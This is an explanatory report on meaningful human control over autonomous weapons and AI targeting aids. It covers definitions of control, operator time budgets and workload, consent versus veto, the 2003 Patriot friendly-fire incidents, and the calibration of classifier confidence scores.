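# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: showing uncertainty, explaining what would change a target assessment, and stopping an attack in time

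## What the human supervisor of a targeting system is supposed to do

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, and software that picks out targets for people to attack. A person has it when they understand an attack well enough, and have the time and the means, to change its outcome. Control is only nominal when a person has the formal power to approve or refuse the machine's recommendation, but in practice their decision does not depend on whether the recommendation is right. Governments have debated the matter since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with regular meetings in Geneva, and the phrase is still in use. On 18 November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, published *Autonomous weapons* (2026),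 a statement warning states that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The ICRC (2026) and many states define it roughly this way. Such a weapon can be crude. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) includes mines, certain loitering munitions, which circle until a target appears, and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. After a person activates the weapon, a sensor reading that matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape, speed and radar signature of a type of vehicle, triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

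A targeting decision-support system is software that recommends targets or ranks evidence but leaves the order to attack to a person. It may also filter surveillance data or forecast enemy movements. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cite reports that such software has been used in Israel's war in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

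Both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems raise the question of human control. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This human step may make decision-support systems safer, and in a submission to the UN Secretary-General the ICRC accepted that such tools, properly designed and used, may help reduce civilian harm. But the software also determines which potential targets the person sees first, and a person who merely passes its suggestions along adds little protection. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, want states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until international rules exist.

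A single weapon can also be either kind of system, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator (the person who supervises the system and can approve, refuse or stop an attack) decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that configuration and rules of engagement, more than hardware, determine which kind of system a weapon is.

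### One attack, from detection to impact

A hypothetical case illustrates the supervisor's role. An army has requisitioned a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, and its enemy is searching for such trucks with drones and a targeting decision-support system. The truck's legal status can change. In the ICRC's interpretation of the law, a requisitioned vehicle is a military objective only while it is in military use.

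Before an attack, engineers choose what the software counts as a sign of a troop carrier, and planners choose the area it watches. When a drone's camera picks up a truck, the software compares the image and the route with its stored patterns and adds the truck to a list of suggested targets. The operator can now make a decision about this particular truck, and can look again, ask for another source or refuse the target. If the operator or a commander orders the attack, the weapon flies for some seconds or minutes, during which the soldiers may get out of the truck and a family may get in. The operator can still stop the attack if a camera is still on the truck, the link to the weapon holds and the weapon accepts a command to turn away. After the last abort point, no command can stop the weapon or turn it away. A damage assessment after the impact may improve the next attack.

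When an autonomous weapon system does the same job, the main human decision comes earlier. Someone activates the weapon, perhaps hours before a strike, with no particular truck in view. This person must foresee, for every vehicle that could match the target profile, what an operator would have checked about one truck. Fleeing civilians drive trucks of much the same shape. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation. It wants the user to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over its whole area and for as long as it is active.

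According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. This supervisor has control by veto, which means the attack goes ahead unless they stop it within a set time. A decision-support system instead gives its user control by consent, so nothing happens until they approve.

In either role, the operator helps meet three duties under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians who take no direct part in the fighting and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible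 to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or pause the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. The ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand do not fulfil this last duty by themselves, because the obligation to cancel continues during the attack. In the truck example, that obligation lasts until the last point at which the attack can be aborted.

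### From a slogan to a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of an empty government promise. In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. But British military doctrine from 2011 had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as legal if its controlling system could assess the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign organisation Article 36, compared the two statements. It also pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters at all, so "human control" excludes nothing unless it is defined further.

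The non-profit Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. First, operators and planners need information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

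In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), analysts at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, feared that the term would become a catchphrase if left undefined, seeming to solve the problem while only renaming it. They looked at how armed forces already use weapons and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers have done the work needed for operators to control the weapon in practice.

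Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful human control, and that any usable definition of the term has to include this case. The pilot may have seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and processors for the decision, and leaves it to computers to guide the missile to its target.

Horowitz and Scharre also identified a lasting disagreement. One school treats meaningful human control as a design principle for ensuring that weapons can comply with existing law. The other, which they call maximalist, treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that satisfied distinction and proportionality perfectly would still be illegal if no person controlled it. They ask the maximalists what problem would remain with such a weapon, and report three answers. A malfunction might leave nobody accountable. Weighing civilian lives against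 military advantage is a moral judgement that people ought to make themselves. And a weapon that is lawful when it works may be catastrophic when it fails, because it can keep choosing wrong targets.

If human control matters only as a way to get lawful results, an operator who never changes anything might be tolerable if the machine is accurate enough, but a maximalist could not accept that operator however accurate the machine is.

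The next attempt came in April 2016. The political scientist Heather Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper with Richard Moyes of Article 36 as co-author, began from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject the use of force by a machine under no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From general reflection on how people control technology, Roff and Moyes then drew four elements:

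- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They spread these over the life of a weapon, from design and training through the attack itself to the inquiry afterwards.

A button-presser and a fighter pilot may both fire within seconds on nothing but machine data, yet only the pilot has meaningful control. The difference must lie in how well each understands what the sensors can and cannot distinguish, who else might be in that airspace, and what the missile will do on arrival. Meaningful human control is hard to test largely because an observer who watched only the button could not tell the two apart.

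Unlike the two earlier lists, the 2016 list includes the possibility of intervening after an attack has started. Roff and Moyes use "timely" broadly, to cover anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow that when a system acts too fast for a human to react, another system may intervene instead. Such an automatic cut-off might well save lives, but it would not give the operator any control.

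In a companion paper, Article 36 (2016), Moyes explained why the formula speaks of individual attacks. Legal judgements apply to "attacks", and one attack may include several strikes on several objects. If an army came to describe a week of autonomous operation across a whole province as a single attack, one legal judgement at the start would cover everything the weapon did, and the law would become looser without being amended. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less predictability and so less control. Article 36 did not insist on the word "meaningful", since "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open.

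### Levels of supervision

Another line of work starts from the psychology of people who oversee machines. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) adapted a five-level scale from research on supervisory control and judged each level. Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which belongs to the campaign against autonomous weapons.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
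|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has a restricted time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

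The verdicts rest on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking jumps to an answer, suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story, so that men loading muckrakes onto a truck can turn into men loading rifles. Deliberate thinking can correct the mistake, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Level 3 therefore invites automation bias, which is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Level 4 adds time pressure, and it lets an attack proceed on the operator's silence, against legal presumptions that protect civilians. (People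 err in the other direction too. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or trusting it less than an equally good human source.)

The blanket rejection of level 3 seems too quick. The Tomahawk experiment is evidence that approval can fail, but it doesn't show that approval must fail. The scale is also based on who proposes and who decides, and mostly leaves out how long they have. Someone who must approve a single target, with an hour to spare and live video, is surely better placed than someone who picks from a ranked list in five seconds, although the first is at level 3 and the second at level 2. Sharkey partly concedes this when he warns that people will tend to accept the top target on a ranked list unless they have time to deliberate. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworked the scale so that level 4 became a person who supervises and can override and abort,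 with no mention of restricted time, so level 4 can now mean having ample time to veto an attack or too little.

The guidelines close with a list of necessary conditions, which is more useful than the levels. A commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in it, have enough time to deliberate, and have a way to suspend or abort it quickly.

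In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed defining meaningful human control by two conditions, rather than by whether a person presses a button or by levels of control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the soldiers have left the truck, and that is a reason not to strike, then the weapon, software, orders and operator should together produce no strike. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's acts be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. On this view, the operator is only one of several possible sources of control, and a weapon might satisfy tracking with nobody at the console. An operator who approves every strike contributes nothing to tracking, because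 the approval does not vary with the reasons.

### Four conditions for the person at the console

Under these definitions, an operator facing a single recommendation needs information, time, a means to intervene and the authority to refuse. The operator needs to know enough about the target, its surroundings and the machine to tell when the machine's assessment may be wrong. There has to be enough time between the first alert and the last abort point to think and then act. The operator also needs a command that reaches the weapon and works, and the authority to refuse an attack, or stop one already under way, and have that decision hold.

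The first three come almost directly from the lists of Roff and Moyes and of Sharkey. Authority is more of an inference, since it is not in any of the definitions. Blanchard and Bruun come closest when they write that reducing the risks of decision-support systems depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs. The demand for accountability also supports including authority, since it would be odd to hold someone answerable for an approval they were not free to withhold.

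More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. An operator who sees the family climb into the truck with a minute to spare has enough information and time to call off the attack, but if the weapon takes no commands after launch, the family still dies. Testing and training also matter, mostly by determining before the alert how well the operator can use the available information and time.

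### What the interface can and cannot do

An operator monitors a weapon system and gives it orders through an interface made up of screens, alerts, buttons and software. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats this interface as critical to control. An operator far from the weapon has hardly any other contact with it or with the place it is about to hit. The interface has to let the operator observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. It also has to support situation awareness, which researchers divide into three steps. For example, a commander perceives enemy aircraft in an area, understands what their presence means for the mission, and projects where they will attack.

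A bad interface can mislead a competent crew. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down. Puscas attributes the error partly to an overcomplicated display, which made the controllers think the airliner was descending towards them when it was not. Puscas also blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, which nobody challenged.

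A good interface is necessary for control but not sufficient, partly because of the second of those causes. Puscas writes that control "does not hinge on interfaces alone". People also exercise control by setting limits beforehand on the types of target, the place and the duration of use, and they need the interface when those limits fail or events make the plan obsolete. Operators also need training so that they understand the system before they use it. An interface cannot lengthen a missile's flight or give a junior officer the authority to overrule a commander.

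People cannot stay vigilant over a machine that rarely requires them to act. The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when they must, a problem researchers call the automation conundrum. Long stretches without a failure also lead supervisors to trust the system too much and lose their skills. Designers can give supervisors small tasks, such as searching for defined objects or answering prompts to check the system's status, but one specialist whom Puscas interviewed thought only meaningful work would keep people alert.

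Putting more information on the screen does not necessarily help. A display might show an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the remaining 13% consists of, and whether the display should present the figure as certainty or uncertainty. Explanations of the machine's reasoning can help operators correct their mistakes, but they can also lead operators to accept an assessment they should have checked further. In intense combat, explanations also add to the workload of operators who have very little time to read them.

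## How much time an intervention takes

An operator who wants to stop a mistaken attack has to get through six steps. A signal travels from the system to the console. The operator notices it, understands the situation, decides what to do and enters a command, and the command travels back to the weapon. All of this has to fit into the time budget, which runs from the first alert to the last abort point:

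*signal to operator + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + signal back < time from first alert to last abort point*

In a hypothetical example, with numbers not taken from any real weapon, a signal takes 1 second to reach the operator. The operator takes 2 seconds to notice it, 5 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button, and the command takes 1 second to reach the weapon, for a total of 13 seconds. If the last abort point comes 12 seconds after the alert, the command arrives a second too late, although the operator did nothing wrong. Halving both signal delays would reduce the total to 12 seconds, which leaves no margin. Understanding and deciding take 8 of the 13 seconds, so shortening them could save the most time, but an operator who skips them is only reacting.

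The total time also has a minimum, because even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second between seeing a problem and acting on it, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), an essay by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics.

The time available to intervene can also shrink after the alert. If the soldiers get out of the requisitioned truck halfway through the missile's flight and a family gets in, the operator has only the rest of the flight to respond, less the time the missile needs to turn away. The operator may get no second alert, because the machine may be unable to detect that the target has changed.

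### Many recommendations at once

A target reviewer rarely has just one target to check. The reviewer's load is the number of recommendations arriving per hour multiplied by the time each review takes, in hours. At 40 recommendations an hour, a reviewer who never pauses has at most 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the load is 1.33, so every hour brings an hour and twenty minutes of work. The reviewer clears 30 recommendations an hour and leaves 10. After six hours, 60 are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait two hours for its check.

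A 20-second check brings the load down to 0.22 and the queue disappears, so a busy unit would be tempted to check that fast. Press accounts of the war in Gaza describe approvals of about this length. The calculation doesn't show whether 20 seconds is long enough to find a mistake.

A load slightly below 1 is still too high, because recommendations come in bursts. Suppose they arrive at random, 40 an hour on average, and every check takes 81 seconds. The load is then 0.9, and standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about six minutes before a check begins. With 63-second checks, the load is 0.7 and the average wait is a little over one minute. Research on supervisors has found a similar limit. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy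 more than 70% of the time.

Arrival rates will probably rise, since software now generates options far faster than staff officers do. In July 2025 the US Air Force ran the second of its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched battle-management crews, then wrote software to help them choose an aircraft and weapon for an already identified target. Crews with the software competed against crews without it. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software needed roughly eight seconds to produce 10 options, while the unaided crews took about 16 minutes to produce three.

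Not all of the 10 options would have worked. The general gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud and bad weather. This kind of error is hard to check for because the proposal looks sensible until somebody considers the weather. If an officer needed two minutes to examine each option, checking all 10 would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews spent drawing up three options of their own.

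These are one officer's rough figures, and he did not say how many of the options were bad. He attributed some of the errors to the two-week schedule and expected later versions to account for factors like the weather. The trial concerned the choice of weapon, so it provides no evidence of how often software picks the wrong target.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

A person who supervises several drones or missiles divides their attention among machines that mostly run by themselves. The usual estimate of how many they can handle is called fan-out. It comes from the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to set it right. The robot takes up a fraction IT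 / (NT + IT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

*fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*

A drone that can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so in theory one operator can run ten of them.

Olsen and Goodrich were cautious about their own measure. Interaction takes longer as robots are added, because the operator has more to remember. Neglect time depends on the person as well as the robot, since someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner. Designers can also raise neglect time by making a robot slower, which may not help anyone.

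Cummings and Mitchell saw a larger problem. The formula assumes that the operator turns to each machine the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not realised that anything is wrong. They added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

With two minutes of waiting, the operator in the example can run four drones instead of ten.

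Cummings and Mitchell put 12 people, most with military or flying experience, in charge of four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The software recorded three kinds of delay.

| Delay | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
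| Drone waits while the operator finishes with another | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Drone needs attention and the operator has not realised it | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

The last kind made up 63% of waiting time in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays in the formula for the busier sessions, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of software support.

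The illustrative budget above allowed 2 seconds for noticing. When noticing went wrong in this simulation, it took more than four minutes on average. The problems included a drone left circling after its operator forgot to fire and another heading into a threat area, and a loud alarm would presumably have shortened the delay. The sample was also tiny, with three people for each of the four versions of the software. But the spread in the table matters for setting a time budget. When the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, a budget that fits the average case will be too short in many others, so designers need to plan for the slow cases.

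*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also finds that the simple formula gives too high a number. It splits neglect time into how long the robot can actually manage by itself and how long its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run. The new model also predicts that the less accurate an operator's estimate of neglect time is, the further the number of robots they can actually run falls below the theoretical maximum.

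None of these formulas accounts for wrong targets. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep working above some threshold of performance, and a drone can meet that threshold while flying towards the wrong truck. An operator who can keep ten drones on schedule may be able to verify the targets of only two or three.

### Consent, veto and what silence means

If the operator does not respond in time, the attack goes ahead under control by veto but not under control by consent.

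Suppose the reviewer receives 40 recommendations an hour but can check only 30, and the other 10 expire before anyone looks at them. If the system needs the reviewer's consent to attack, 10 possible targets get away, which can be a military problem because some of them may be about to fire on the reviewer's own side. If the system attacks unless the reviewer vetoes it, it attacks 10 objects that no person has examined, endangering anyone inside them.

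Veto does reduce the operator's work, which is its attraction. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators with this version did best on several measures of performance, though they also showed signs of automation bias. Their predicted capacity still dropped by 36% once the waits went into the formula, because even with so little to do they lost track of events. Thirty seconds is also short beside the 81.5 seconds that operators typically took to deal with a drone in trouble. (The comparison is rough, because the average covers all four versions and includes replanning a route, which is harder than pressing a veto button.)

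Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared consent and veto directly in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft in a search for targets, under manual control, consent and veto. The software's advice was always right for some of them and right 95% of the time for the rest, and the experimenters didn't tell them which group they were in. People performed clearly better under consent than under veto or manual control. This is somewhat at odds with the good scores for veto in the other simulation, but each experiment had only a dozen participants, so neither result is strong evidence. Whatever the scores, consent and veto place the risk of a late response on different people, because the attack goes ahead under veto but is held up under consent.

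In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the American Patriot air-defence system as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people who had to approve each shot could not keep up. But the same system may also have to operate where most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

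### Catching up after a long watch

A supervisor who controls a weapon by veto may see nothing unusual for hours and then have to understand a situation in seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 Iraq war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The best measurements of this catching up come from research on self-driving cars. In a simulator, a car drives itself and then signals the driver to take over, and the experimenters time the response. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers at motorway speed with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

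Drivers can take control of an automated car faster than they can understand the traffic around it. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people traffic clips lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the other cars. People's grasp of the positions stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given 5 seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of this research, covers takeover performance as well as takeover time.

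Most of the differences between a targeting operator and these drivers make the operator's job harder. A driver can look up and see the road, but an operator sees only what sensors and software put on a screen, and the software may be the source of the error. The car alerts the driver when it needs help, whereas a targeting system that has misidentified an aircraft displays it as a threat without warning of the mistake. Judging whether a blip is a missile or a friendly jet also takes specialised training, while braking is a familiar reflex. The operator does have the advantage that watching the screen is their whole job, so they are not occupied with something else, such as email, when an alert comes. The driving figures are probably closer to a minimum than to a typical value for operators, and nobody should copy them into a weapon's time budget.

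### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The two shoot-downs are the best-documented failures of human supervision over a highly automated weapon.

Patriot's operators have control by consent in its semi-automatic mode and control by veto in its automatic mode. According to Hawley, the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is cluttered and friendly aircraft are common, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army came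 out of that war with great confidence in the automatic mode. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

The first shoot-down happened in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

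The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, far more than Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew had no warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a full picture of the airspace and had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery therefore had only one way to identify the aircraft, the one that failed.

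A minute is long by the standards of the six steps. The crew had time to press a button or not, but very little time to understand what they were looking at. The inquiry also concluded that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting might have killed them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found that they had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

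After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, this added a consent step to a veto system. On 2 April, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order unknowingly gave consent to an attack. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

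Central Command's account differs. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified headquarters, which designated its path as a missile track. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews in both incidents had done what they were trained to do.

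A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, conducted the official American review. It found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. It also found that air-defence units shared too little information and that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war. In 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

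With a ratio like that, a system can be very reliable and still give bad advice. Patriot shot down only about one in every 20,000 friendly flights. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records that US batteries carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs that percentage, and it was a good reason to doubt the system's advice.

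The crews were badly prepared for such doubts. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never included this information. The Army's inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills". In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

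The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by barring Patriot units, after the second shoot-down, from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more before the war ended. The rule protected aircraft, but it required units to ask a distant headquarters for permission, and Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that to be practical.

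The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training. That year, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when something unexpected happened.

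## How a targeting system estimates its own uncertainty

The Patriot crews of 2003 had never learned how often their system misclassified aircraft. Modern image-recognition software attaches a confidence percentage to each classification, but this doesn't fully supply the missing information, because the percentage covers only some of the ways a classification can be wrong and is often too high.

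### What a confidence score measures

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar systems, divides target recognition into two stages. Detection finds the places in a large image where a target may be, and classification names the type of object there. The classifier is now usually a neural network, a program that engineers fit to thousands of labelled example images. For every type of object it has learned, the network computes a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%:

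*confidence in one type = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all types*

Suppose a network classifies vehicles into three types, and one vehicle gets a raw score of 4 for military truck, 2 for civilian truck and 1 for bus. Softmax converts these scores to about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest percentage is the confidence score, which software often compares with a threshold. In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2022), a slide presentation for a US military audience, a robot marks a "friendly truck" on its map if the confidence is at least 0.5. Otherwise it marks an unknown vehicle and moves to get a better look.

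The 84% may not be the probability that the label is right, since nothing in the formula makes labels with a score of 84% correct 84% of the time. The shares add up to 100% even when the vehicle is something not on the list, such as a tractor. The 84% is also not the probability that the truck is a lawful target, because that does not depend on the label alone. A requisitioned civilian truck can be a lawful target, and a military truck full of soldiers who have surrendered may not be one.

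### Four sources of doubt

The first source of doubt is an image made noisy or ambiguous by fog, distance or leaves in front of the vehicle. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) gives the example of forest animals that blend in with the branches. More training images would not settle what such a picture shows, but a second picture from another angle might.

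Gaps in training data cause epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how such gaps affect vehicle recognition in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground in any weather, day or night. The networks had to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle from viewing angles missing from their training images. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

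The same ignorance is more severe when the network meets a kind of object it has never seen, because none of the labels it can assign is correct. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, cites earlier research in which most detectors were overconfident when they gave unknown objects a known label. According to *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles*, birds cause this problem for systems that look for hostile drones.

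Shaya found that a partly complete image library can be worse than a uniformly poor one. When none of the 40 types had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. Shaya then added images at the test angle for 30 of the types, and accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. The network misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types. It did fairly well on the 30, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that it was failing on the rest.

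The last source of doubt is outside the image. The image of the truck may be sharp and the label correct, while the report that the army has requisitioned it is a week old or refers to a different truck. No score computed from the image reflects either problem. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss complains that there is too little analysis of how attackers reach the level of certainty the law requires. Such analysis depends heavily on understanding where the intelligence came from.

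### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that of the cases it gives 80%, about 80% are right. To check this, testers run it on labelled images, group the results by confidence and count the correct answers in each group. This is an invented example with 1,000 vehicles:

| Stated confidence | Vehicles | Correct labels | Actual accuracy | Gap |
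|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning* (2023) defines as the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 points, or 0.09. The bottom row matters most for targeting. An operator who trusts the 95% figure expects 25 mistakes among those 500 vehicles, but there are 75.

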